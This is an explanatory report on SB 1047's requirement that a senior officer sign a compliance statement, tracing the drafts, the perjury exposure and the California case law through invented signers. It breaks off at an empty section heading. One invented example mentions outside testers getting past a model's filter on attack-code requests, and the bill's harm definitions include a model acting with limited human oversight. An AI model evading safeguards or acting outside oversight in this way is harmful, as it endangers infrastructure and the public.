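# Signed compliance statements by senior officers in US frontier AI legislation

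## What is an officer's compliance attestation, and what was SB 1047?

An attestation is a signed statement by a named person that certain facts about compliance with a rule are true. Executives of American companies already sign such statements when they apply for permits to discharge wastewater and when they publish accounts. Some bills on advanced artificial intelligence would extend the practice to developers of the largest AI models, with a senior executive signing a statement that the company had met its safety duties. The main example is California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) of 2024.

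In this report, an attestation is a statement, issued after a decision, that something meets specified requirements. This sense comes from international standards and appears in the glossary of computing terms kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The same entry includes an unrelated sense, which is providing a digital signature for measurements stored securely in hardware, after which whoever requested the measurements checks both them and the signature. "Certification" is easier to misread. In the standards vocabulary that NIST also records, it means an attestation by a third party, but until August 2024 the drafts of SB 1047 used it for a filing in which the developer's own officer vouched for the developer, with no outsider involved.

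### The five parts of an attestation

Suppose that a developer called Northfield AI has released a model called Kestrel, and that its chief technology officer, Ruth Adler, sends the state's Attorney General a single page. The company, the model and the officer are all invented. The page reads:

> I am the chief technology officer of Northfield AI. Before we released Kestrel on 12 January, our staff ran all nineteen tests listed in our safety plan. I have read the test reports and questioned the head of testing about them. I understand that the state can penalise me for a statement I know to be false.

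The usefulness of an officer's compliance attestation depends on who signs it, what the signer asserts, what they must know or have checked, who receives it, and the consequences if it is false.

Lawmakers usually want a senior officer such as Adler to sign. The federal rule on water-discharge permits, eCFR's *Signatories to permit applications and reports*, requires a "responsible corporate officer" to sign a corporation's application. A vice-president who runs a main part of the business qualifies, but a plant manager qualifies only if authorized to make decisions that govern the plant, including its long-term compliance with environmental law. For routine reports, the officer may delegate the signature in writing to someone such as a plant superintendent. If a junior test engineer had signed Northfield's statement to the Attorney General, the signer would have known more about the tests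 than Adler but had less authority to act on them.

Adler states only that the staff ran nineteen tests, not that Kestrel passed them or is safe. An investigator with the test logs could check her statement in an afternoon. Someone who signs a water permit application also asserts that the information in it is true, accurate and complete, and that qualified people gathered it under a system designed for the purpose. This broader statement gives readers more to rely on, but it also contains more that the signer could get wrong.

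Senior people rarely do the work they vouch for, so they may not know first-hand whether what they sign is true. The US Environmental Protection Agency addressed this problem in its hazardous-waste rules, as EPA (1986), a letter to the carmakers' trade association, explains. The carmakers wanted to add the phrase "to the best of my knowledge and belief" to several forms. Marcia Williams, who directed the agency's Office of Solid Waste, declined. She wrote that the agency had required a fairly senior signer for permit applications. Because that person might have no first-hand knowledge of the facts, the agency let them rely on inquiries among the staff who had gathered the information. The agency did not require a senior signer for the manifest, the form that accompanies a shipment of waste, and it expected whoever signed to know the contents first-hand.

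A regulator that wants a powerful signer generally has to accept second-hand knowledge, and it partly compensates by requiring the signer to ask questions. The federal rule on chemical-accident plans, eCFR's *Certification*, requires the signer's belief to be "formed after reasonable inquiry". Adler's page also describes the inquiry, so it would contain a false statement if she had never opened the test reports, even if the staff had run every test.

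The recipient matters because a statement is of little use to someone who cannot act on it. The Attorney General can investigate Northfield and sue it. If Adler had posted the same statement on the company's blog, more people would have read it, but hardly any of them could have demanded the test reports. In the March 2024 version of SB 1047, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes it, developers would have filed with a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, whose staff would have reviewed the filings each year and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. Under the final text, developers would have filed directly with the Attorney General.

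The consequence of a false statement comes last, and it may be criminal, civil or injunctive. A criminal consequence is a punishment that follows a conviction. Punishments in California include imprisonment and fines, as listed in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 15*. A civil consequence is usually money that a court orders the losing side to pay. A civil case carries no risk of jail unless someone disobeys a court order, which is why, according to UW Law's *Three-Minute Legal Talks*, courts require less proof. An injunction is a court order to refrain from a particular act, as California defines it in Justia's *Section 525* (2023). For example, a judge might forbid Northfield to continue selling access to Kestrel.

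These consequences can fall on different parties. Only a human being can go to prison, whereas a civil penalty may fall on the company and cost the signer nothing. The water-permit formula is aimed at the individual, because whoever signs acknowledges "the possibility of fine and imprisonment for knowing violations". The drafts of SB 1047 were similarly aimed at the individual. They required the officer to sign under penalty of perjury, which makes a wilfully false written statement on a material matter a crime, as if the signer had spoken under oath.

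### Safety plans, audits and responsible persons

Three other devices in AI legislation do related work, and people often run them together with attestation.

A published safety plan sets out what a company intends to do. Northfield's plan lists nineteen tests, and anyone can read and criticise the list. But the plan doesn't show whether staff ran the tests, and no individual has vouched that they did. Adler's page is a signed report of whether staff ran them.

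An outside audit also reviews what the company did, but someone else conducts it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the vocabulary of testing and inspection, distinguishes first-party activity, done by the organisation being assessed, from third-party activity, done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. Adler's page is first-party on any reading. The distinction depends on who controls the work, so if Northfield hires consultants and directs them, the result is still first-party.

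*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of an AI developer as rigorous third-party verification of the developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper also describes a trade-off that is directly relevant to attestation. A company's own statements can draw on everything its insiders know, but the company has an interest in what those statements conclude. Outsiders may not have that interest, but they may also have too little information to judge the risk.

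Even when a developer is audited, it matters whether a named officer vouches for what the developer says, as long as auditors must take some of it on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Only at the highest level could they rule out deception on a matter of substance, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

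The remaining device is simply to name a responsible person. A law can require a company to put a senior manager in charge of compliance. In that role, the manager signs nothing and makes no statement to the state that could prove false. If the law also requires an attestation, a different officer may sign it.

SB 1047 in its final form used all four: a published plan, an annual outside audit, designated senior personnel and an officer's signed statement.

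### The scheme of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that promote it, and Wiener's office listed three in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, supported the bill. A coalition of industry associations and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it by the time of its first committee analysis in spring 2024. The Legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024).

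The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to developers of a "covered model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The two thresholds coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If computing cost half as much as that, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the model was covered, so falling prices would have raised the effective threshold. The March version had no cost condition and covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks.

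Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned, or further trained, someone else's covered model would have become a developer itself if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the computing thresholds by regulation, but the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation.

The bill was about catastrophes. A "critical harm" meant one of the following, where a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

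- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded cases in which a model was part of larger software but did not materially contribute to the harm.

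Before training began, the developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, on which most of its other duties depended. The protocol had to describe the developer's safeguards, its procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down completely. It had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to readily tell whether the developer had followed them. This matters to an officer who must later sign a compliance statement, because specific instructions are much easier to check than general goals. The developer also had to review the protocol every year and publish it, with redactions to protect trade secrets, public safety and the like.

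The bill also required the developer to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, and it barred the developer from releasing a model while such a risk remained. Reasonable care is an old legal standard. California's Civil Code, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited as the existing law, already holds people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The standard's requirements for AI developers are much less settled. The bill directed courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risk. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer that fully followed its protocol could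 still lose in court.

From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and provide any unredacted material the audit required. The lead auditor would have had to sign a report on the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance had real power to do the job. The developer would also have had to send the Attorney General a separate statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, every year and within 30 days of a model's first release.

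The Attorney General would have enforced these requirements and could read the unredacted protocol and audit report on request. The office could file a civil action seeking penalties, damages or an injunction, but the bill gave it no new criminal charge to bring.

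## What did SB 1047 ask the officer to sign, draft by draft?

Every version of SB 1047 required the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly filing that the company had complied with its safety duties, but most of the other terms changed. From April 2024 until August, the officer would have signed a certification of compliance under penalty of perjury and sent it to the Frontier Model Division. The final text dropped the penalty of perjury and required the officer to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General, explaining how they had checked compliance. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists twelve printed versions of the bill. The changes that mattered most to the signing officer came on 16 April, 20 June and in August.

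### Three certifications in the February bill

The bill that Wiener introduced on 7 February provided for three filings with the Frontier Model Division, only one of which needed an executive's signature.

Two of the filings were for developers who wanted to be exempt from most of the bill's duties. A developer could claim the exemption by making a "positive safety determination", which the April draft renamed a "limited duty exemption". It had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A hazardous capability was one that would make a catastrophe, such as a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon, significantly easier to cause.

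A developer could make this determination before training if the new model would perform worse on all the relevant benchmarks than either a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or a model that already had its own determination. This might have suited a company that planned to use a great deal of computing power to train a weather-forecasting model. The company would then have filed a certification, under penalty of perjury, giving the basis for its conclusion.

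A developer that made no determination before training had to test the finished model, and could make one then if the results allowed it. It then had to file a certification of compliance that gave the basis for its determination, the test methods and the results. The deadline was "within 90 days and no more than 30 days after" the model's commercial or public release. The bill did not say when the 90 days began, though the drafters presumably meant the date of the determination. This certification had no perjury wording.

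Developers without a determination had to file the annual certification, the one the officer had to sign. In it, they had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and the outcome of the capability tests, and assess the risk that the safety and security protocol would fail to prevent harm even if they followed it. The Division could ask for other useful information and would set the format and filing date. The annual certification had no perjury wording either.

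The February bill put the perjury clause and the executive's signature in different filings. The pre-training certification had to be made under penalty of perjury, but the bill didn't say who had to sign it. It required "the developer" to file, and that could be a corporation. A senior officer had to sign the annual certification, which the bill didn't place under penalty of perjury.

In the operative text, the part of the bill that would have become law, the pre-training certification was the only filing that expanded the crime of perjury. The digest, a summary printed at the head of the bill, could reasonably lead a reader to think that the officer also signed the annual filing under penalty of perjury. It describes that filing simply as a "certification of compliance", and its next sentence begins "By expanding the scope of the crime of perjury".

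The digest mentions perjury because expanding a crime affects whether the state must reimburse local agencies. California's constitution requires reimbursement for certain costs the state imposes on them, but not for costs that arise only because a bill creates or changes a crime. The bill's last section used that exception to deny reimbursement.

### Perjury reaches the officer on 16 April

The drafts of 20 March and 8 April did not change the officer's annual certification. The 8 April draft, which followed the California Senate Judiciary Committee's vote on the bill, contained a protection for developers who made a good-faith error in a pre-training determination. The bill would treat such a developer as having complied with the rules on those determinations if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. The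 protection did not cover errors in the annual certification.

The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) added the phrase "under penalty of perjury" to the officer's clause. Under that penalty, the officer's annual filing had to certify "compliance with the requirements of this section". The same draft added the phrase to the post-testing certification, so all three filings now carried it. The digest also changed, and from then on it described the annual filing accurately.

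These were Wiener's own changes. The legislation-tracking service FastDemocracy lists them in its bill history as author's amendments, made a week before the bill's second committee hearing.

The contents of the annual certification had not changed since February, but the officer now signed it under threat of prosecution. It covered compliance with "this section", which contained nearly all the developer's safety duties. Some were concrete, such as giving the Division a copy of the protocol. Others required judgement, such as implementing all relevant guidance from NIST and the Division, along with industry best practices, and not training a model if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

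The 16 April draft also made the exemption optional. Earlier versions required every developer to work out before training whether it could make a positive safety determination. Under the new draft, a developer could skip that assessment and accept the full set of duties, and would then have no pre-training certification to file.

The annual certification then stayed the same through the drafts of 30 April, 16 May and 5 June, but the certifications tied to the exemption changed. By 5 June, the California Legislature had reworded the post-testing certification so that a developer had to file it whether or not its tests showed that the exemption applied. For fifteen days, starting with the 5 June draft, the bill also set a lower standard for claiming the exemption. Instead of excluding the possibility of a hazardous capability, developers had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model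 had none, which the draft defined as something short of "full certainty or practical certainty".

### The exemption disappears in June

The 20 June draft dropped the limited duty exemption and both certifications attached to it. The California Assembly's privacy committee had proposed removing the exemption in amendments that also introduced mandatory outside audits starting in 2028. From the 20 June draft on, the bill required every developer of a covered model to file the officer's annual certification for as long as the model, or any version of it that the developer controlled, remained in commercial or public use.

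The officer's filing also changed. The developer now had to describe the critical harms that its model might cause or enable, rather than the model's hazardous capabilities. The Division could no longer ask for other useful information. Instead, the developer had to describe for the first time how the "signing officer", a term new to the bill, had verified compliance, including which materials the officer had reviewed.

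A new certification of compliance was due within 30 days of a model's first commercial or public release. Like the annual certification, it was made under penalty of perjury, but the text did not specify who had to sign it or what it had to contain. It kept the release deadline from the old post-testing certification but dropped the test results.

From 2028, the annual certification also had to include a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor. In the 3 July draft, the California Legislature made only one change to the officer's clause, replacing this certificate with the developer's most recent audit report. The certificate would have supported the officer's statement. But the auditor had to list in the report any failures to comply that it had found, so an officer could have certified compliance under penalty of perjury and attached a document that listed violations.

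### A statement to the Attorney General

The California Legislature printed two more drafts in August, on the 19th and the 22nd. By the second, the bill no longer required either filing to be made "under penalty of perjury", amid complaints that it could send executives to prison. The Attorney General could still enforce the bill through civil actions. The new digest no longer mentioned perjury, and the Legislature removed the section denying reimbursement to local agencies because the bill no longer expanded a crime.

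The certification became a "statement", and it went to the Attorney General because the bill no longer created a Frontier Model Division. The Division would have published a summary of what it found in the certifications, funded partly by a filing fee. The final text did not require anyone to publish anything about the statements. It exempted safety protocols and audit reports held by the Attorney General from California's public-records law, but not the statements, so a journalist could still have requested one.

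The August text required more of the officer in one respect, the filing due within 30 days of release. That filing now had to be "a statement described by" the annual clause, so it needed the officer's signature and the full list of contents. The 30 days could also now start when the developer put a model into use internally, before any release.

The table sets out the changes. The annual filing's signer, the chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer, was the same throughout.

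| Version (2024) | Officer's annual filing | Other filings | Filings under penalty of perjury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Certification to the Frontier Model Division: hazardous capabilities and test outcome, risk that the protocol is insufficient, other information the Division wants | Pre-training and post-testing certifications for developers claiming a positive safety determination | Pre-training only |
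| 20 March, 8 April | No change | Protection for good-faith errors in pre-training determinations, present by 8 April | Pre-training only |
| 16 April | Same contents, now under penalty of perjury | Determination renamed "limited duty exemption" and made optional | All three |
| 30 April, 16 May, 5 June | No change | Post-testing certification due with or without the exemption, by 5 June | All three |
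| 20 June | Critical harms replace hazardous capabilities; officer's verification process added; auditor's certificate from 2028 | Exemption and its certifications dropped; new certification within 30 days of release, with no named signer | Annual and 30-day |
| 3 July | Latest audit report replaces auditor's certificate | No change | Annual and 30-day |
| 19 and 22 August | Statement to the Attorney General; no audit report attached | 30-day filing takes the same signer and contents as the annual one | None |
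| 3 September (the version sent to the governor) | Same as 22 August | Same as 22 August | None |

### The final text of section 22603(f) and (h)

Subdivision (f) of section 22603 required a developer to submit an annual "statement of compliance with the requirements of this section", signed by the officer, if the model or any derivative that the developer controlled was still in, or available for, commercial or public use. Derivatives included unmodified copies of the model and copies combined with other software.

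The statement had to contain at least three things:

- **Possible harms.** The developer had to assess the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model or its derivatives might reasonably cause or materially enable. It also had to report the outcome of an assessment that the bill required before release, of whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling such harm.
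- **Weaknesses of the protocol.** The developer had to assess the risk that it could comply with its own safety and security protocol and still fail to prevent those harms.
- **The officer's checks.** The developer had to describe the process that the signing officer used to verify compliance, the materials that the officer reviewed, and the testing or other evaluation done to support the statement. It also had to give contact information for any third parties it relied on to validate compliance.

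The July draft had called for "the nature and magnitude of critical harms", as though a developer could look these up, while the final text called for "an assessment" of them. The new wording suited the subject better, because a careful and honest assessment can still turn out to be wrong. But the overall claim of compliance kept its form and covered everything in section 22603, including duties to take reasonable care. The August amendments left open the harder question of whether anyone could truthfully sign such a claim about a frontier model.

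SB 1047 required a description of the officer's checks but set no minimum for them, whereas the federal rule on chemical-accident plans requires a reasonable inquiry. An officer who read a two-page summary and asked no questions could have satisfied this part of the clause by saying so. Few executives would want to send the Attorney General such a description, and much of the provision's effect would have come from that reluctance. The contact details would also have given investigators a list of outsiders to call.

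No draft prescribed the words of the statement or allowed the officer to add "to the best of my knowledge". Until August, the drafts had the Division prescribe the format, and it could have settled both points then. The final text didn't assign that task to anyone, so each developer could have written its own form.

Subdivision (h) contained the 30-day duty. The 30 days began when the developer first made the model available for commercial, public or foreseeably public use, or first used it for anything beyond training it, reasonably evaluating it, or complying with state or federal law.

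### A model released on 1 March 2026

Suppose that the governor had signed the bill, and that Northfield AI, the invented developer from the earlier example, released a new covered model called Osprey on 1 March 2026. Northfield had used Osprey only for training and evaluation before then. Its first statement would have been due by 31 March. Ruth Adler, the chief technology officer, might have signed something like this:

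> Northfield AI has complied with section 22603 for Osprey. Before release, our staff assessed whether Osprey could cause or materially enable a critical harm. They concluded that, without safeguards, it could help a skilled attacker disable a regional power grid, with damage above $500 million. They found that it offered no comparable help with biological weapons. Our protocol relies on a filter that blocks requests for attack code. Outside testers got past the filter in 3 of 400 attempts, so a patient attacker might succeed even if we follow the protocol fully. I read the protocol, the final test reports and the security team's record of exceptions. On 19 March I questioned the head of testing about the three failures. For this statement, staff repeated twelve of the sixty cyberattack tests. We relied on Harrow Testing to confirm the results, and its contact details are attached.

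The Attorney General would have learned more from the second and third paragraphs than from a bare claim of compliance. Northfield says that it has complied but also admits that its safeguards sometimes fail. These statements are consistent if the remaining risk is not unreasonable, a judgement the Attorney General could have disputed.

Adler wouldn't have needed to attach the test data, but Northfield would have had to keep a record of the tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as Osprey was available and five years after that. Adler might have had to sign before any auditor had reported, because the bill set no due date within the year for the annual audit report.

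The next deadline is less certain. The bill required a statement "annually", but once the Division was removed, nobody was responsible for setting the date. On a cautious reading, Northfield had to file again within a year of its first statement, by 31 March 2027 at the latest. On a looser reading, it could have filed on any date in 2027, up to 21 months after the first statement.

Earlier internal use would have brought the first deadline forward. If Northfield's engineers had started using Osprey for their ordinary programming on 2 February, the statement would have been due by 4 March, three days after the public release. Northfield would also have had to finish its assessment of critical harms before the engineers started.

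If Northfield had launched a coding assistant built on Osprey in June 2026, it would not have had to file another 30-day statement, because it had already filed one for Osprey. It would have had to keep filing annual statements until it withdrew both Osprey and the assistant. If Northfield had instead published Osprey's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, other people could have kept running copies for years after Northfield stopped offering it. The bill classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, and only derivatives that the developer controlled extended the annual duty, so Northfield could probably have stopped filing once it no longer offered Osprey itself. But the duty also lasted while "the covered model" remained in public use, and a court might have taken that to include the copies.

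## Could an executive have been jailed for an honest mistake?

Under the drafts of SB 1047 that carried the perjury clause, California could have jailed a signing officer for lying in a certification of compliance, but not for making an honest mistake. The state's Supreme Court settled in 1898 that an honest mistake isn't perjury. Critics who warned that officers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse were therefore wrong. But one section of the Penal Code would have created a real risk for officers who signed while aware that they didn't know whether the certification was true.

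### The claim and the reply

The best-known version of the claim came from Y Combinator, a start-up investor, in a June 2024 letter that about 140 AI start-ups also signed. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quotes the letter's warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

The trade group Chamber of Progress argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers would have to imagine every harmful use of any app built on their model, and that those who failed at this impossible task could face a perjury charge and up to four years in prison. It reprinted an example from Dean Ball, a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, in which an attacker who writes poor English asks a chatbot for a professional email in the name of a wastewater plant's IT director,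 then uses it to steal passwords. Ball thought the developer might face a perjury investigation, which he compared to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a more careful claim in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*. It warned that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the Frontier Model Division could go to jail for perjury. That was accurate if the misrepresentation was deliberate.

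Senator Wiener answered both firms on 1 July in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, and that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model's performance do not qualify. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) agreed with him on this point.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to Wiener on 2 August with the critics' best legal argument. The firm accepted that he was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct. But it objected that officers would have to swear to imprecise things, such as the magnitude of harms a model might reasonably cause, and decide which risks to mention and how to describe them. It argued that they could be prosecuted for omitting a dire consequence, however unlikely.

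### What a prosecutor would have had to prove

Section 118 of the California Penal Code covers people who lie under oath or in a written statement made under penalty of perjury. The officer's certification would have been a written statement of this kind. Section 2015.5 of the Code of Civil Procedure gives the usual form for such statements, which can replace a sworn affidavit. The signer declares under penalty of perjury that the contents are true, adds the date, and either gives a place of signing in California or states that California law applies. An officer who signed outside California would have had to include the statement about California law.

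California judges use a standard instruction to explain the crime to jurors, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025). For a written certification, the prosecution must prove that the signer:

- certified something under penalty of perjury, where the law permitted this;
- wilfully stated that information was true while knowing it was false;
- gave false information that was material;
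- knew that the penalty of perjury applied;
- intended to certify falsely;
- signed the document and delivered it to someone else, intending it to circulate as true.

A signer who believed the statement is not guilty, even if the belief was mistaken. This defence would have been especially useful under SB 1047, because the officer had to certify compliance with a statute. If an officer thought the company's cybersecurity was "appropriate in light of the risks", as the July draft required, and a court later disagreed, she would have misread the law but would not have been guilty, because she believed what she signed.

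A prosecutor must show more than Andreessen Horowitz suggested when it argued that "willfulness" in California means only a willingness to commit the act, along with knowledge of the facts. In *People v. Hagen* (1998), a California Supreme Court case about a highway patrol officer's false tax returns, the state's Attorney General argued for a similar definition, citing perjury as an example. The court answered that willfulness in perjury means more than acting on purpose. It still upheld the officer's convictions, because the evidence showed that he knew the returns left out income.

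The materiality requirement protects signers from prosecution over trivial errors. In court proceedings, a false statement is material if it would probably influence the outcome. That test doesn't suit a compliance filing, which may not be part of any proceeding. In *People v. Hedgecock* (1990), the California Supreme Court dealt with the same problem in the financial disclosures of Roger Hedgecock, a former mayor of San Diego. It asked whether a reasonable person would consider the error or omission important in judging a candidate's fitness for office or an official's freedom from bias. For SB 1047, a court would probably have asked whether a reasonable regulator would consider the falsehood important in judging the developer's safety measures. A wrong date on a test report would rarely be material, but a missing test might be. The jury decides whether the information was material, and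 the signer needn't have known that it was.

The prosecution needs more than one witness's word to prove that a statement was false, though the additional evidence may be circumstantial. If it alleges several false statements in one count, jurors must also agree on which of them was false. A prosecutor could not have argued that an officer's certification was wrong about one of the bill's many duties without saying which.

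Perjury carries a sentence of two, three or four years under section 126 of the California Penal Code, so the Chamber of Progress stated the maximum correctly. Since a sentencing reform in 2011, most people who receive such a term serve it in a county jail. Judges can also grant probation. Hedgecock received three years of probation with a year in jail as a condition. The Supreme Court later reversed his perjury convictions because the trial judge had not let the jury decide materiality. The defendant in *People v. Rubio*, a 2004 California Court of Appeal case, had received three years for a single count.

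A foreign executive convicted of perjury under California law could have faced deportation as well as jail, because that crime counts as an "aggravated felony" under immigration law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held this in *Ho Sang Yim v. Barr* (2020).

### Section 125 and the signer who does not know

Wiener described perjury as an intentional lie. Section 125 of the California Penal Code makes the crime somewhat broader by treating an "unqualified statement" of something the signer doesn't know to be true as a knowing falsehood. Neither Wiener nor Brookings mentioned the section, and Andreessen Horowitz left it out of its argument about perjury. Read alone, the section seems to prove the critics right, because nobody can know that a frontier model is safe, and anyone who certified without qualification that one was safe would be committing perjury.

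A trial judge once read the section in roughly that way, and the California Supreme Court corrected him in *People v. Von Tiedeman* (1898). Carl Von Tiedeman, on trial for trying to record a forged deed, said a woman had tricked him by posing as the owner of the land. Shown a photograph, he testified that it was "certainly" the woman, and the state then prosecuted him for perjury, saying the photograph showed someone else. The judge told the jury that a person can believe something false but cannot know it, so if the photograph showed another woman, Von Tiedeman had sworn to something he did not know and was guilty.

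The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because that reasoning would let a jury convict a man who was sure he was telling the truth. It held that section 125 does not create a separate crime and that courts must read it with section 118, including the word "willfully". A witness commits perjury under section 125 only if he makes an unqualified statement, knows that he doesn't know whether it is true, and intends others to take it as fact. He is then guilty even if the statement turns out to be true, but carelessness in forming a belief is not enough.

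Hagen quoted this reading with approval a century later, so it is well established. The line between carelessness and conscious ignorance is less clear in practice. The California Court of Appeal (1959) upheld the conviction of a witness who said he had been drunk and had relied on what was written on a prescription form. The court wrote that he had spoken "rashly and recklessly" about something he did not know, and that this "might well constitute perjury". It also said this was not a case of honest mistake, so the decision doesn't contradict the older one, but a prosecutor could cite it against an officer who made no effort to check the statement.

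Jurors might also find the distinction hard to apply. The standard instruction includes an optional sentence, based on section 125, that omits the requirement that the signer be aware of not knowing. Jurors would have to infer this requirement from the separate sentence on mistaken belief.

### Three signers

Suppose that the July draft had become law, and that three chief technology officers, all invented, each signed a false certification of compliance.

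Suppose Ruth Adler of Northfield AI read the protocol and the test reports and questioned the head of testing before she signed, but nobody noticed that a software fault had cut off the model's longer answers during the cyberattack tests. The fault made the model look much less capable than it was, and four months after release an attacker used the model to shut down a regional power grid. Adler would not have been guilty of perjury, because she believed what she signed, even if another hour of checking would have revealed the fault. Northfield could still have faced a civil case over the harm.

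Paul Renner of Lindholm Labs signed without checking. Whether he committed perjury depends on what he was thinking. If he assumed that the compliance team had done its work, as it had in earlier years, he was careless, but Von Tiedeman would probably have protected him. If he realised that he did not know whether the company had complied, section 125 would have applied.

A prosecutor would probably have looked first at another part of Renner's filing, the required description of his own checks. If the filing listed test reports that Renner had never opened, he had made a false statement about his own conduct. The company's document logs could help to prove it, and neither side would have needed to argue about section 125.

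Ines Duarte of Calder Systems certified compliance a week after her head of testing emailed her that the team had skipped a required test to meet the launch date. The California Legislature's July draft included a duty to ensure that the protocol "is implemented as written", so her certification was false and she knew it. The email and the test logs would have been the evidence. She would have had a defence if she had honestly believed that the protocol allowed staff to substitute another test, but not if she had only thought the test unimportant and the jury considered it material. If she had corrected the filing soon afterwards, jurors could have taken that as a sign that she had not meant to certify falsely.

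Ball's wastewater example resembles Adler's case but is even weaker. The attacker's later use of a chatbot would not show that the developer's certification was false when the officer signed it, let alone that the officer knew it was false. Under the July draft, an attack on infrastructure counted as a critical harm only if the model gave "precise instructions" for it, and a polite email does not contain such instructions.

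### Swearing to a judgement about risk

Adler's case is easy partly because she had no doubts. Most people who understand frontier models would have some, and the drafts made it easier to be honest about some duties than about others.

The July draft held the safety and security protocol to a "reasonable assurance" standard, which by definition fell short of certainty. An officer could therefore have certified that the protocol met the standard while thinking that it might fail. The definition also ruled out the claim, which Brookings attributed to some opponents, that the bill required developers to prove or guarantee that every possible use was safe.

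The ban on releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm was harder to swear to, because it depended on whether the risk existed, not on how carefully the developer had looked for it. An officer who certified compliance with the whole section was also implicitly certifying that there was no such risk. Suppose Adler thought there probably wasn't, but that her tests might have missed something. If she signed without qualification, she would have been stating something she knew she could not be sure of, which is close to what section 125 describes.

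A conviction would still have been unlikely. Whether a risk is unreasonable is a judgement, and courts treat sworn judgements differently from sworn facts. In *People v. Dixon* (1950), an ambulance driver had estimated his speed before a collision at 20 to 30 miles an hour, then later swore that it had been above 50. The California Court of Appeal upheld his perjury convictions because other evidence showed that he had never held the opinion he gave. By that reasoning, Adler would have been guilty only if she did not believe the risk was acceptable. The certification also had to assess the risk that the protocol would prove insufficient, so she could have stated her doubts there. But no court ever ruled on an SB 1047 certification, and a cautious lawyer would have warned her that the question was untested.

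The Legislature could have narrowed that gap with a few words. The California Legislature's *AB 1625* (2005), a bill on reports by state agencies, has agency heads declare under penalty of perjury that a report is true, accurate and complete "to the best of his or her knowledge". Dixon shows that this phrase does not protect liars, because prosecutors can still prove that the signer believed something else. But it would have helped Renner, who knew very little and could truthfully have said that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had complied. Requiring signers to make reasonable inquiries first would have addressed that problem.

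Critics had a better case against the pre-training certification that developers needed for an exemption under the early drafts. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, a critic named Lengerich argued that perjury makes sense for statements about the past but not for interpretations of future risk. A false prediction is not perjury if the signer believed it, so honest developers were safer than he suggested. Still, it was strange to put an unqualified prediction about an untrained model under penalty of perjury. The exemption was gone by 20 June. In August, Andreessen Horowitz still objected that developers would have to certify risks before their products were commercially available, although both remaining certifications applied only to models already in use or on offer.

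Andreessen Horowitz's worry about omissions was more current. Hedgecock's case shows that prosecutors can bring perjury charges over what a signer leaves out of a required disclosure. An officer who never thought of a particular harm could not have knowingly concealed it. One who had read a staff memo about the harm, judged it far-fetched and left it out would have had a defence, but would have needed to explain the memo. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the filings less informative. That seems likely, since an extra paragraph takes little effort and removes one possible charge. Officers could also have kept records of the advice they took. *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an article critical of the bill, suggested that relying on experts could help show that an officer had not intended to lie.

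### How often California prosecutes false declarations

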